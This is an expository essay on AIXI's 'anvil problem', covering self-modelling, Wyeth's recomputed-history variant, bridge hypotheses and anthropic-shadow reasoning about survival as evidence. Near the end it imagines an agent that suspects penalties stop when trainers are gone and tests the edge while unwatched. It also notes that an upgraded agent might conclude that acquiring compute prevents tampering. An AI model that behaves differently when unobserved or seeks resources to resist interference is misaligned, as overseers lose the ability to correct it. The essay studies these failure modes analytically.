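AIXI plans with programs that produce percepts, and none of those programs contains the machine that does the planning. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that a physical AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". According to the Alignment Forum wiki entry *Anvil Problem*, his reason was that AIXI cannot represent the possibility that an event in the outside world might change how it computes. Its definition assumes that it will choose the best action at every step up to its horizon, even if an anvil has already destroyed the computer it runs on.

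Yudkowsky made the same claim about AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to length $l$ and running time $t$ per step. If he is right, AIXI is biased about its own death, and no amount of indirect evidence would correct the bias. Bensinger defends this view in a dialogue between "Rob", who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and "Xia", a fictional defender of AIXI.

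### The argument from program length

AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs, and Bensinger argues that this makes it underestimate its chance of dying. Suppose a 500-bit program reproduces everything a robot has seen and then keeps producing similar percepts. To predict that the percepts will stop when an anvil lands, the program would need an extra instruction, such as "halt when the anvil fills the camera's view". If that takes 20 bits, the longer program starts with about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. Both programs fit the past equally well, so the ratio never changes while the robot lives. A robot that expects 100 more units of reward would calculate an expected loss of about 0.0001 units from dropping the anvil on itself, and would do so for any larger gain.

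AIXI's expectations, if not of its own destruction, would depend on its past. Bensinger suggests that an AIXI that has only seen a laboratory would expect to keep seeing it. If grit had sometimes blurred the camera lens, AIXI might even expect a clearer view once the camera was gone.

Xia proposes letting programs print 0, 1 or 2, where 2 means "DEATH". The designers would then delete every program that prints a 0 or 1 after a 2. Rob replies that program length causes the same problem. For any program that prints the past followed by endless 2s, he says, a shorter one prints the past followed by more 0s and 1s.

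Xia points out that a learner that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 should seriously consider that 2 and then 0 forever will follow, although it has never seen an endless run of zeros. Rob accepts this but doubts that an agent's life just before a fatal fall would look like a countdown. Its rewards will have gone up and down many times, and every earlier run of zeros will have ended. He says that expecting a symbol that has never appeared is more like expecting the next number to be "PINEAPPLE". He also argues that a person whose toaster has burned and cut them all morning should not conclude that the next attempt to make toast will end the universe.

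Another of Xia's patches would delete all hypotheses in which good rewards follow a sign of imminent death. The designers would then need a list of such signs, and Rob doubts they could write down every pattern of pixels a camera might record just before a fatal event.

### Programs that fall silent

Many programs stop producing output without an instruction to stop, contrary to what the argument assumes. For example, a program might check each whole number from 1 upwards and print those that equal the sum of the cubes of their digits. It prints 1, 153, 370, 371 and 407. No larger number qualifies, so the program searches forever without printing a sixth number, and it would need extra code to print one.

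Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author, pointed out in a comment on Bensinger's essay that even if designers exclude halting programs, AIXI's mixture contains programs that loop forever without further output. Wyeth sees no reason why such a program could not sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis. These programs contribute to the gap that Martin and colleagues interpret as a chance of death.

Bensinger's rule about program length therefore does not hold for all programs, but it could still hold for the ones relevant here, which describe a robot and an anvil. Such a program could simulate the physics of the robot's world and use a readout rule to select which simulated events to print as percepts. The table compares three possible readout rules.

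| Readout rule | Output after the anvil lands | Reward AIXI expects afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Signals: print each signal that reaches the processor | Nothing | None |
| Location: every millisecond, print the voltages at the processor's location | Readings from the wreckage | Depends on the wreckage |
| Exemption: print each signal that reaches the processor, but after a crash print what an intact camera would see | The laboratory, as before | About the same as before |

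Only the exemption rule needs extra code to handle the crash. Cyan, the statistician who commented on the essay, argued similarly that a program predicting normal experience after the crash must exempt one lump of matter from the laws that govern everything else, which makes the program longer. If the exemption takes 30 bits, the program's weight falls by a factor of about a billion.

The commenter itaibn0 objected that every program to which AIXI gives significant weight must treat that lump as special, because AIXI's percepts and actions correlate with it. Cyan replied that AIXI can learn this special status from experience, and that it is compatible with ordinary physics. All three rules in the table refer to the processor, which adds to the length of each. The exemption rule also needs extra code to change the readout when the processor breaks.

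Cyan's argument does not count against the location rule, which is about as short as the signal rule but makes AIXI expect random readings instead of silence. If the program interpreted the wreckage's random readings as rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rewards would average 0.5. An AIXI that currently receives a reward of 0.3 per step would then have a reason to drop the anvil. If a broken reward wire reads as 0, AIXI will avoid the anvil just as if it had predicted death. Engineers could influence this prediction by making the wires read as 0 when disconnected and briefly unplugging them while AIXI is running.

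Bensinger's argument gives good reason to fear that AIXI would start out reckless, but it does not establish that AIXI must stay that way. A full simulation of physics takes a long program, and a robot that has just been switched on has seen little that would justify the extra length. A short program that extends the pattern of recent images will have more weight. As the robot gathers experience, such short programs get details wrong and lose weight to programs that describe the machinery. Nobody in the exchange calculated how long the competing programs would be for a realistic world, and the lengths depend on the programming language.

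Wyeth added that the probability of silence eventually approaches zero. To see why, suppose that the true world is deterministic, that the agent's percepts never end, and that the world's shortest program has $K$ bits. The probability AIXI gives to the percepts it actually receives can never fall below that program's weight, $2^{-K}$. At each step, a loss of $L_t$ multiplies this probability by at most $1-L_t$, so

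$$2^{-K} \le \prod_t (1-L_t).$$

With $K = 1000$, AIXI can assign death a probability of one half on at most 1,000 steps. This limits false alarms about actions that AIXI takes and survives, but it does not directly limit the probability of death AIXI assigns to dropping an anvil, because AIXI has never dropped one.

### The hypothesis "this machine is me"

Bensinger has another objection, which would apply even if AIXI correctly predicted silence. He distinguishes physical hypotheses, about what the world is like, from indexical hypotheses, about where in the world the reasoner is. He writes that "AIXI can entertain every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical hypothesis." One of AIXI's programs might simulate a scientist who knows every detail of AIXI's hardware, but no program amounts to the thought "this machine is me". In Bensinger's view, even a program that halts predicts that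 everything will end, not that the world will continue without AIXI.

Cyan disagreed, because AIXI's programs can model whole universes, including times when the agent no longer exists. Under the signal rule, for instance, the program continues to simulate the world after the processor breaks, including people sweeping up the pieces, but prints none of this.

AIXI can therefore represent a world without itself, but that part of the simulation doesn't affect its choices, because its expected reward depends only on its percepts. Suppose a robot could save a hundred parcels by letting a closing door crush it. An agent that cares about parcels should weigh that outcome against its other plans, but AIXI counts nothing that happens after its last percept. The commenter jimrandomh suggested defining an agent's goals over its model of the world, so that the agent could find itself in the model. Another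 commenter, Houshalter, had no idea how to write a program that would do this.

AIXI may not need to regard its hardware as itself in order to protect it. The commenter dankane imagined that AIXI finds a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. AIXI could make a trivial change to BRAIN and see that its own actions now have different effects. Bensinger found the scenario reasonable but thought AIXI would regard BRAIN as a tool, like a shovel, and would experiment on it more carelessly than on something it took to be itself. He also thought AIXI would never expect damage to BRAIN to interrupt its own inputs, outputs or thinking. Dankane answered that AIXI would expect such damage to stop its outputs from affecting its later inputs, and that this was reason enough to be careful.

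Dankane seems right about complete destruction, provided that AIXI has to act to earn its reward, because it would then have reason to protect whatever it needs in order to act. Partial damage is harder for AIXI to foresee. For example, a fault might make the processor select the worst action on every tenth step. AIXI plans as if it will always choose the best action, so it would overlook the fault unless one of its hypotheses described something that changes its actions after it has chosen them.

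### A destroyed twin

People learn about fatal danger partly from what happens to others. Bensinger argues that AIXI cannot do this because it does not represent itself as one mind among many. Among commenters, matheist questioned this claim and cromulented defended it. If AIXI observes an anvil destroying its identical twin, AIXI's own percepts continue, so the twin's destruction is only one more percept. AIXItl also cannot fully model a duplicate of itself, because a complete model of an AIXItl is too large for its own hypotheses.

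Matheist then strengthened the example by putting several AIXItls in a room with cameras and mirrors, where each can plug into the others and read their observations and rewards. After some years, one of them might find that the simplest explanation of all the percepts treats every machine in the room alike, including its own. If an anvil then falls on one machine and the others read garbage from its socket, they can infer that an anvil would do the same to them.

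Program length supports matheist here. Suppose there are eight machines and a readout rule takes 300 bits. A program that uses one rule for all of them needs three more bits to specify which machine's percepts to print as its own. A program with an unrelated rule for its own machine needs about another 300 bits. A more serious rival uses the common rule but exempts its own machine from the effects of anvils. Only the exemption makes this program longer, but if that takes 30 bits, the common rule without it is still favored by a billion to one.

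Cromulented is right that the twin's destruction is only a percept, but percepts are the only evidence any learner has about other agents. This one favours programs that describe what anvils do to such machines, and the shortest of those programs probably cover the observer too. The size limit also matters less here, because predicting that a flattened AIXItl will do nothing takes very little computation, even though predicting everything a working one will do may take as much as AIXItl itself.

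### Recomputing past actions

The Alignment Forum entry mentions that a careful redefinition of AIXI's "off-policy" behaviour might patch the anvil problem in practice. Behaviour is off-policy if it follows a history containing actions the agent would not have chosen. AIXI's definition does not settle what it should do after such a history. Wyeth worked out one such redefinition after discussing the problem with Hutter, who has always expected AIXI to avoid anvils. They disagreed for some time before they noticed they were assuming different off-policy behaviour.

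The obvious approach is for AIXI to accept the record of its past actions and act as well as it can from there. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game from a friend who has been playing badly. The friend's mistakes are not evidence about the rules of the game.

Suppose engineers insert an electrode into a robot's processor, and the robot moves its arm to the right when AIXI would have moved it to the left. The record contains the action "right", followed by an image of the arm moving right, so AIXI concludes that its commands still work as usual. If AIXI learns anything about electrodes from this, it learns that they are harmless, even though the engineers have interfered with its thinking.

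Wyeth's version ignores the recorded actions and reconstructs the history as follows:

1. It works out which action it would have chosen at the first step.
2. It combines this action with the first percept it actually received, and works out which action it would have chosen next.
3. It continues in this way up to the present, always using the real percepts.
4. It updates its hypotheses on the reconstructed history and chooses its next action.

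The reconstructed history shows the action "left", followed by an image of the arm moving right. Suppose this happens in five separate tests, and that the arm normally moves the wrong way once in a hundred times. The probability of five mismatches is $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion, if the electrode is harmless, but they are almost certain if it reverses the action. Even if AIXI had considered a reversal a thousand times less likely than a harmless electrode, it would now consider a reversal about ten million times more likely.

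AIXI can then generalise from the tests, which have taught it that small disturbances in its processor temporarily corrupt its actions in ways that follow from physics. A short program that explains this will probably also predict that crushing the processor corrupts them permanently, perhaps with zero reward forever. Wyeth therefore expects his version to avoid the anvil. Although it still does not model its choices as depending on the processor, it does predict that the processor can change what those choices lead to.

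Wyeth also compares two situations. In one, somebody tampers with his version of AIXI, changing its chosen actions according to some rule. In the other, nobody touches AIXI, but the environment changes its actions according to the same rule. He proves that every sequence of percepts has the same probability in both, so the expected reward is also the same. If the rule is computable, the second situation is an ordinary environment of the kind AIXI can learn about.

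The theorem shows that tampering is no worse for this agent than a difficult environment would be for AIXI. AIXI can make a fatal mistake in a difficult environment before it has learned enough, so the theorem does not imply that AIXI will avoid the anvil. The argument about the anvil is informal and requires engineers to prepare AIXI before giving it powerful actuators. They would have to expose it to data about the world and tamper with its processor without destroying it. AIXI would also need to see its own actions, for example in a mirror. It would still have to generalise from temporary to permanent damage, because it can never observe permanent damage to itself.

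Wyeth acknowledges another limit, which is that a real machine could only approximate AIXI, and its choices would improve with more computation. After an upgrade, it might compare its old choices with the ones it would make now and mistake its earlier errors for tampering. It could then conclude that acquiring more computing power prevents tampering. Wyeth could not prove whether this would happen. His version of AIXI also can learn that it is part of the physical world only from effects on its performance. Observing that computers exist may not be enough. He doubts that it can reason from the fact of its own existence, but is unsure whether this matters in practice.

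### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger prefers replacing AIXI's prior to patching its behaviour. In AIXI, the link between the world and experience is fixed, because a percept is whatever the program prints. AIXI cannot evaluate whether seeing a "3" is the same event as a particular pattern of bits in a particular circuit. Bensinger proposes an agent that uses bridge hypotheses, which it can revise as evidence comes in, to identify its percepts with physical events. The agent would look for the simplest lawful world in which its data were likely to arise.

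He gives no formula, but a prior in Solomonoff's style could assign a world $w$ and a bridge $b$ the joint weight

$$2^{-K(w)-K(b\mid w)},$$

where $K(b\mid w)$ is the length of the shortest program for the bridge, given the world. A robot with this prior might start out unsure which of two computers it runs on and find out by watching which one responds when it thinks. If it then considers an anvil falling on that computer, the simplest bridges will find no physical events left to identify with its percepts.

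The commenter laofmoonster doubted that bridges solve the problem, and asked where a bridge hypothesis encodes that one end is a self. A bridge could also link the robot's percepts to its processor until the anvil lands, and to a camera across the room after that. The prior penalises this bridge because it is longer, but Cyan had already made the same argument about AIXI. A readout rule already performs part of a bridge's function.

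AIXI's programs do lack a model of where its actions come from, because AIXI supplies the actions from outside the programs. A full bridge hypothesis would also identify the physical process that chooses the agent's actions, so the agent could predict how damage to that process would change its choices. Bensinger concedes that nobody has shown a prior over such hypotheses would give better results than Solomonoff's.

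### Agents that predict their own actions

One way to bring the agent into its own hypotheses is to have it predict its actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, joint AIXI, which uses a single universal distribution for both. They show that it can fail to learn even a trivial environment in which each percept copies the agent's latest action, if an adversary selects the actions. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself.

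Solomonoff normalisation fixes this failure in deterministic environments, but the guarantee covers only histories that never end. Normalising also removes the gap between the total probability and one, which could have represented death. A designer who wants both the fix and a way to represent death would have to add an explicit symbol for death before normalising.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which other researchers developed. Its hypotheses have access to an oracle that lets them describe agents as powerful as reflective AIXI itself, so they can include the process that produces the agent's own actions. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, so Wyeth and Hutter find it unclear how it would treat improvements to its own hardware.

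A more radical proposal is infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel present as a formal theory of naturalized induction. In episode 14 of AXRP (2022), a podcast on AI safety research, Kosoy explains that the underlying theory, infra-Bayesianism, is meant for learners that cannot assume their hypotheses include the true environment. An agent smaller than its world is one such learner.

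*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on reflective oracles and keeps much more of AIXI. Each hypothesis describes a complete universe, including the agent and how it learns. The usual guarantee that Bayesian predictions converge applies if the true universe is among the hypotheses, and the framework provides a broad class of hypotheses for which this condition holds.

The prior assigns higher probability to universes with similar agents, because one description can cover several of them. This supports matheist's inference from the destroyed twin. An agent that explains itself and its twin with the same short description has reason to expect an anvil to affect both in the same way.

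The framework can also represent the agent's own destruction, since a hypothetical universe can switch, when an anvil lands on the agent, to the extra symbol that completes a semimeasure. But the agent may still predict this incorrectly, because the convergence guarantee doesn't cover actions the agent never takes. The framework is mainly applied to cooperation, such as two identical agents playing a prisoner's dilemma.

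Predicting its own actions may even mislead an agent about danger. These agents reason evidentially, which means that they treat their own choices as evidence about the universe they are in. Suppose an agent thinks anvils are equally likely to be fatal or harmless. It expects that agents like itself would drop one on themselves 1% of the time if anvils are fatal and 50% of the time if they are harmless. Given that it drops the anvil, the probability that anvils are fatal is

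$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.01}{0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.02.$$

The agent would therefore conclude that dropping the anvil is fairly safe, because agents like itself rarely drop it when doing so is dangerous. Good independent evidence makes this error much less serious. If the agent has seen enough crushed twins to put the odds that anvils are fatal at a million to one, the same reasoning lowers those odds only to 20,000 to one.

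## What surviving so far tells an agent about danger

A robot that has never seen an accident or read a warning still has its own survival as evidence about fatal danger. It is slightly more likely to survive each step in a safe world than in a dangerous one. The longer a Bayesian agent survives, the more confident it should therefore become that its world is safe, even if the world is dangerous.

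### Fifty survived steps

Suppose a robot starts out giving equal probability to two worlds. In the safe world, nothing can destroy it. In the dangerous world, it has a hazard of 5%, meaning a 5% chance of dying at each step if it has survived until then. The two worlds otherwise look the same, and death comes without warning. After $n$ survived steps, Bayes' rule gives the dangerous world a probability of

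$$p_n = \frac{0.95^n}{1+0.95^n}.$$

The probability $p_n$ that the robot assigns to being in the dangerous world falls from 50% at the start to 37% after 10 steps, 7% after 50 and 0.6% after 100. The robot's estimate of the hazard is $0.05\,p_n$, which falls from 2.5% to 0.36% over the first 50 steps. If the robot is in the dangerous world, the true hazard is still 5%.

If 1,000 such robots start in each world, all 1,000 are still running in the safe world after 50 steps, and about 77 in the dangerous one. Each survivor believes that it has a 7% chance of being in the dangerous world. That is right on average, since about 7% of the survivors are there, but those 77 robots greatly underestimate their danger.

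If the 923 destroyed robots could update on their own destruction, each would raise its probability for the dangerous world to 100%, and the average over all 2,000 robots would stay at 50%. But only the survivors still have beliefs, so no robot ever thinks the danger more likely than it did at the start.

If the world is dangerous, an outside observer who can reset the robot after each death has a 92% chance of seeing at least one death within 50 steps. One death is enough to rule out the safe world. If the observer sees no death, both the observer and the robot put the probability that the world is dangerous at 7%, but only the observer could have seen a death and learned from it.

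These beliefs affect what the robots do. Suppose that at step 50 somebody offers each survivor armour that removes the danger completely but reduces its reward from 1 to 0.9 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, wearing the armour is worth 90 in either world. Going without it is worth 100 in the safe world and about 16 in the dangerous one, so a robot should refuse the armour if it gives the dangerous world a probability below about 12%. The robots' probability falls below that threshold after 40 steps, so all 1,077 refuse. Together they can expect about 101,200 units of reward, compared with 96,900 if they had all accepted. But the 77 in the dangerous world lose more than four fifths of the reward they could have expected with the armour.

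### Risky worlds and their safe twins

Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for AIXI and similar Bayesian agents. They start with a risky environment $\mu$, in which the semimeasure loss $L$ is again the chance of death. Normalising $\mu$ produces $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, the same environment without death. In the example, the safe world is the normalised version of the dangerous one.

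Whenever the agent survives a step, Bayes' rule changes the ratio between its beliefs in the two environments by a factor of $1-L$:

$$\frac{w_\mu}{w_{\text{norm}}} \;\longrightarrow\; (1-L)\,\frac{w_\mu}{w_{\text{norm}}}$$

The ratio therefore never rises, and it falls at every step that carries some risk. The more danger AIXI survives, the more strongly it favours the safe twin. Only AIXI's own death could be evidence for the risky environment, and AIXI cannot update on that. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave an observer to see them.

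A good prior limits how many agents are misled in this way. Suppose the robots start with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the dangerous world. When a fraction $S$ of the robots in that world are left, their odds are $20S$ to 1. The odds are even when $S$ is one twentieth, so at most one robot in 20 survives long enough to consider the safe world more likely. If the safe twin's shortest program is 20 bits longer than that of the dangerous world, AIXI starts with odds of about a million to one in favour of danger. To reverse those odds, it would have to survive about 270 steps at a 5% hazard, which about one agent in a million does.

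Martin and colleagues also prove that if the true environment is computable and risky, AIXI's estimate of the hazard tends to zero, with probability 1, along the sequence of actions it takes. They add up the expected squared differences between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe twin over all future steps. The total is finite, at most $\ln 2$ times the length in bits of the twin's shortest program, so the differences must shrink to zero. Death has probability zero in the twin, so its probability in AIXI's predictions also tends to zero. The proof relies on the Solomonoff prior and does not cover Bayesian agents in general.

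Martin and colleagues prove the same limit for safe environments, so AIXI seems bound to become certain of its survival whether or not this is justified. They do not discuss why this is less alarming than it sounds. The limit describes an agent that survives forever, and an agent with a constant 5% hazard has zero probability of doing so. An agent has a positive chance of surviving forever only if the risks along its path can add up to a finite total, which requires the true hazard to shrink to zero as well. AIXI's estimate is therefore correct in the limit for almost every agent that survives forever.

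In the earlier example of a shaft that becomes safer after every fall, with risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, a robot has a 50% chance of surviving forever. As it survives, the odds it gives the risky environment over the safe twin fall toward half their original value, so a robot that began with even odds ends up giving the risky environment a probability of about one third. It never finds out which environment it is in, but it eventually expects almost no risk in either.

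Underestimating a hazard therefore does harm in finite time. About half of the robots in the dangerous world die within 14 steps, while they still give that world a probability of at least one third. About 24% survive for 28 steps, by which time their estimate of the hazard has dropped below 1%. These robots live for another 20 steps on average, and their estimate, already less than a fifth of the true hazard, keeps falling.

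### The cliff

An agent that avoids a danger keeps believing the danger is real. In the cliff example from Martin and colleagues, AIXI never jumps if it expects a jump to be fatal, so the ratio of its beliefs in the true environment and the safe twin stays the same. After a billion steps, AIXI is almost certain it will go on living, but it still believes that a jump could kill it. It would become sure of its immortality only by taking risky actions and surviving them.

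Surviving lowers an agent's estimate of a danger only if the agent was exposed to it, so the armour has the same effect as staying away from the cliff. If the robots receive the armour at the start, when they consider both worlds equally likely, going without it is worth only 58 on average, so they put it on. They then survive every step in either world, learn nothing about the danger and never have a reason to take the armour off. A robot that starts with the same beliefs but has to go without armour for the first 50 steps will refuse it afterwards, if it is still alive.

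### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers doubt that survival is evidence of safety at all, because an agent that checks whether it is alive will always find that it is, however dangerous its world. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) apply this reasoning to human extinction in *Anthropic Shadow*. People cannot find evidence in the geological record of a catastrophe that would have left nobody to look for it. They call these hidden events the anthropic shadow, and argue that it makes people underestimate the risk of such catastrophes.

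In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as a supervolcanic eruption happens in a given period with probability $P$, and humanity survives it with probability $Q$. Given that people exist now, the probability that it happened is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.1$, this is 1/11, so survivors would find traces of far fewer eruptions than they should expect in future. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the true probability is 5.5 times the estimate. This factor grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero, and for events that nobody could survive, they say we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

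Hut and Rees inferred that particle accelerators would not destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, with far more energy than any accelerator could produce in the near future, and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues reply that anyone alive to check would find the Earth intact, however dangerous such collisions were. They recommend evidence that does not depend on our survival, such as observations of exploding stars in other galaxies.

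If the robot in the example applied this reasoning to itself, it would ignore the 50 steps it has survived. The 5% hazard is always fatal, so $Q = 0$. The robot would still give the dangerous world a probability of 50% and would accept the armour.

### The firing squad and the record of eruptions

The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and hears the shots, but finds that every marksman has missed. Leslie thought that the prisoner should look for an explanation, even though he would not be there to wonder about it if they had killed him. Suppose there were ten marksmen and each misses by accident one time in ten. The chance that all of them missed by accident is one in ten billion. Even if the prisoner had thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that they had agreed to spare him, he should now consider an agreement about 10,000 times more likely than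 an accident.

The prisoner was certain to be alive if he was thinking about the matter, but he might not have survived to think about it. The robot's 50 steps are like 50 shots from a gun that either fires blanks or has a 5% chance of killing with each shot. *Against Anthropic Shadow* draws the same conclusion from Russian roulette, where a survivor has reason to believe they picked up the safer of two guns.

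Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives the most detailed criticism. He argues that people's beliefs should depend on the evidence they have, and that whether they could easily have had different evidence is irrelevant in itself. He imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, who both study the Earth's record of eruptions. Jill would still have existed if an eruption had ended life on Earth, so the anthropic shadow does not affect her, and she can treat the record like a series of coin tosses. Jack knows everything she knows about eruptions, and the only other thing he knows is that he is Jack, which is no more likely on one eruption rate than on another. The two should therefore give the same estimate, just as the robot and an outside observer who sees it alive at step 50 should both estimate 7%.

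Thomas also explains what goes wrong with the factor of 5.5. Suppose geologists find traces of ten eruptions over 110 generations, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. One hypothesis is that an eruption occurs in half of all generations, and the other is that it occurs in one in 11. Given that people survived, the first hypothesis predicts about ten eruptions, because a violent world has survivors only where eruptions were unusually rare. The second predicts about one. On this comparison, the record favours the first hypothesis by about 800,000 to 1.

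But the comparison takes survival for granted, and survival is also evidence. Surviving 110 generations is about $3 \times 10^{24}$ times more probable on the second hypothesis than on the first. Together, the record and the survival overwhelmingly favour one eruption in 11 generations, the frequency in the record. Thomas accuses Ćirković and colleagues of considering only the record. Every death is final for the robot, so it has no record of survived disasters, and its survival is the only evidence left.

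Survival can still mislead someone who looks only at survivors. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this shows little about the diet, because the researcher would probably have found ten centenarians even if it were unhealthy. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence. Similarly, if a shop sells only robots that have survived 50 steps, and would have had one in stock in either world, a customer learns nothing from the robot's survival. A robot that has been running since step 0 is like one of the young people chosen at random. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) argues that such selection problems can arise for anything that might have been selected, not only for observers.

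### Choosing a policy before the danger

Another way to test the anthropic shadow is to ask what an agent would want its future self to believe. In *Anthropically Blind*, King (2023) imagines a coin that either always shows 0 or shows 0 and 1 with equal probability. Each hypothesis starts at 50%. Before each toss, a player states the probability of a 1, and a friend gets more cookies the more accurate the forecast is. If the coin shows 1, the player dies, but the friend still gets the cookies.

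After seven zeros, Bayes' rule gives the fair coin a probability of 1/129, so the chance of a 1 on the next toss is 1/258. A player who believes in the anthropic shadow would still say 25%. If the player must choose between these forecasts before the game starts, the shadow forecast gets the friend about 30 fewer cookies in expectation on the eighth toss alone, out of a possible 1,000. King concludes that someone who reasons with the shadow has good grounds, by their own standards, to stop.

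The armour gives the same result. Before the first step, the robots could decide whether those still alive at step 50 will accept the armour. The decision doesn't affect robots that die earlier, so the robots need to compare only the survivors' totals, which are 101,200 for refusing and 96,900 for accepting. A robot that used the shadow would accept and do worse on average.

In his general argument, King replaces each dead agent with one that can only "do nothing" and receives whatever utility the dead agent would have had. No agent ever stops existing, so no outcome goes unobserved, yet every policy has the same value as before. Martin and colleagues use much the same idea to prove that death is equivalent to a permanent state with zero reward. King still considers it obvious that nobody has experience of situations in which they died.

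Surviving 40 steps changes the robots' decision about the armour, so a commenter on King's essay went too far in objecting that information about a deadly game reaches the player only when it is no longer useful. But survival can only move the decision towards refusing the armour. A robot in the dangerous world that starts by giving danger a probability of 10% will refuse the armour at once, and every step it survives will make it more confident that it was right. Without evidence from elsewhere, it can never discover its mistake in time to correct it.

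Repeated narrow escapes can also make an agent believe in what King calls an "anthropic angel", an unknown mechanism that protects it from death. A safe twin is such a hypothesis if the world is full of visible dangers that the agent somehow survives. King points out that these escapes should make the agent *less* worried about the next danger, whereas believers in the shadow take them as a warning. His reasoning is sound if the prior probability of an angel is reasonable, but an agent whose prior makes angels too likely would soon take dangerous risks.

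### The example under different rules

The answer can also depend on how an agent reasons about its own place among observers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an agent reasons as if it were a random member of a reference class, which is some group of observers in the actual world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the agent also considers a world more likely in proportion to the number of observers in it.

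If each world contains a single robot that is conscious from the start, SIA and SSA both agree with Bayes' rule and give the dangerous world a probability of 7%. They disagree if each world contains 1,000 robots and only those still intact after 50 steps are ever switched on. This is closer to the human case, since life on Earth had to survive for billions of years before anyone could study its history. The safe world has 1,000 observers and the dangerous one about 77. SIA still gives the dangerous world 7%, because it has fewer observers. SSA gives it 50%, because every observer in either world finds that it has survived.

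The shadow appears here only because there are many robots. With one robot in each world, the dangerous world has a 92% chance of containing no observer. Anyone who exists can rule out that case, so SSA again gives a 7% probability that the world is dangerous. With ten robots in each world, the probability is about 36%. *Against Anthropic Shadow* similarly notes that our existence can explain why the universe seems finely tuned for life only if many worlds actually exist.

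Taylor (2023) argues in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow too* that SSA and SIA both treat survival as evidence of safety. In the comments, she and a reader discuss 100 planets that go through a cold war, which destroys either 99 of them or only ten. Ordinary updating on survival favours the safer hypothesis by 90 to 1. SSA favours it by only about 48 to 1 if the reference class includes people before and after the war, and a surviving planet has as many people after it as before. The probability of being an observer after the war is then 1/101 on the dangerous hypothesis and, as Taylor calculates, 90/190 on the safer one. The reader points out that SSA does not update at all if the class contains only people who live after the invention of nuclear weapons. Taylor agrees but thinks this is an odd class to choose, since it would also undo the doomsday argument, a well-known argument from SSA that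 humanity is likely to end sooner than it seems.

The table applies these rules to the example with 1,000 robots in each world, after 50 steps.

| Rule | Who counts as an observer | Probability of the dangerous world |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, applied to each survived step | Makes no difference | 7% |
| SIA | Makes no difference | 7% |
| SSA | Every robot, including those destroyed | 7% |
| SSA | Every robot once before the danger, and each survivor once more after it | 12.5% |
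| SSA | Only the survivors | 50% |
| Anthropic shadow | Only the survivors | 50% |

For a single-lifetime learner, 7% is the most defensible answer. It was already running at step 0, when it could have turned out to be any of the 1,000 robots, so it has no good reason to exclude the destroyed ones from its reference class. The human case is harder because nobody was there at the beginning. Thomas thinks people should match their beliefs to known chances in both cases, but he acknowledges that philosophers who study such problems dispute this principle.

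AIXI does not have to choose a reference class, because each step it survives is another percept in its history. Wyeth doubts that his modified version of AIXI can reason from the fact of its own existence, but it would not need such reasoning to reach 7% in this example.

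## Learning about fatal danger from pain, near misses and mentors

An agent's own survival can lower its estimate of a danger but never raise it. An agent can learn that the world is more dangerous than it assumed only from evidence it lives to use, such as an injury, a narrow escape or advice from someone who knows more.

### Punishment near the edge

In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia, the fictional defender of AIXI, proposes to train AIXI to avoid danger without changing its prior. The trainers would lower its reward slightly when it starts to lift an anvil above its head, and reward it for moving away from the rim of a volcano. AIXI would then avoid such dangers without understanding death.

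Rob, who speaks for Bensinger, accepts that this can work if the robot never needs to go near the danger. A robot that does cancer research can stay away from cliffs, but one that rescues mountaineers has to work near them, where a single wrong movement may be fatal.

Xia then suggests a long training phase in which trainers make barely safe changes to AIXI's hardware. They might hold a magnet to a fuse and let AIXI see its right arm slow down. Rob has three objections to relying on such training.

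He points out that AIXI would learn what its trainers consider deadly. If it meets a danger they would not notice, it will expect no punishment and have no reason to be careful.

Rob also argues that small, temporary penalties do not teach permanent loss. AIXI might suspect that there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, and jump to find out. Suppose a robot expects a reward of 0.5 per step and has $\gamma = 0.99$, so its future is worth 50. Its trainers have taught it that going over the edge costs 1 unit, after which life continues as before. It gives probability $q$ to the hypothesis that the bottom of the cliff pays 1 per step forever, which would be worth 100. Jumping then looks better than staying if

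$$100q + 49(1-q) > 50,$$

which means a $q$ above about 2%. If the robot knew that the fall would kill it unless the hypothesis were true, it would jump only if $q$ were above 50%.

To make the robot equally cautious through punishment alone, the trainers would need a penalty of 50, which equals all the reward it would otherwise receive. If rewards cannot go below 0, the trainers would have to withhold all reward for about 460 steps to come within 1% of that penalty. Bensinger likewise concludes that the penalty might have to be as large as AIXI's maximum future reward, and warns that fear of the penalty could then dominate everything AIXI does.

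Rob still objects that AIXI will see the trainers' hands approach the punishment button before each penalty. It will correctly suspect that the penalties stop when the hands are gone. As a good Bayesian, it will test this by going to the edge when nobody is watching, and the test will confirm its suspicion.

The objections that trainers can be mistaken or absent apply less to the magnet, because it slows the arm regardless of what anyone believes or whether anyone is watching. Wyeth's version of AIXI, which recomputes its past actions, relies on similar experiments.

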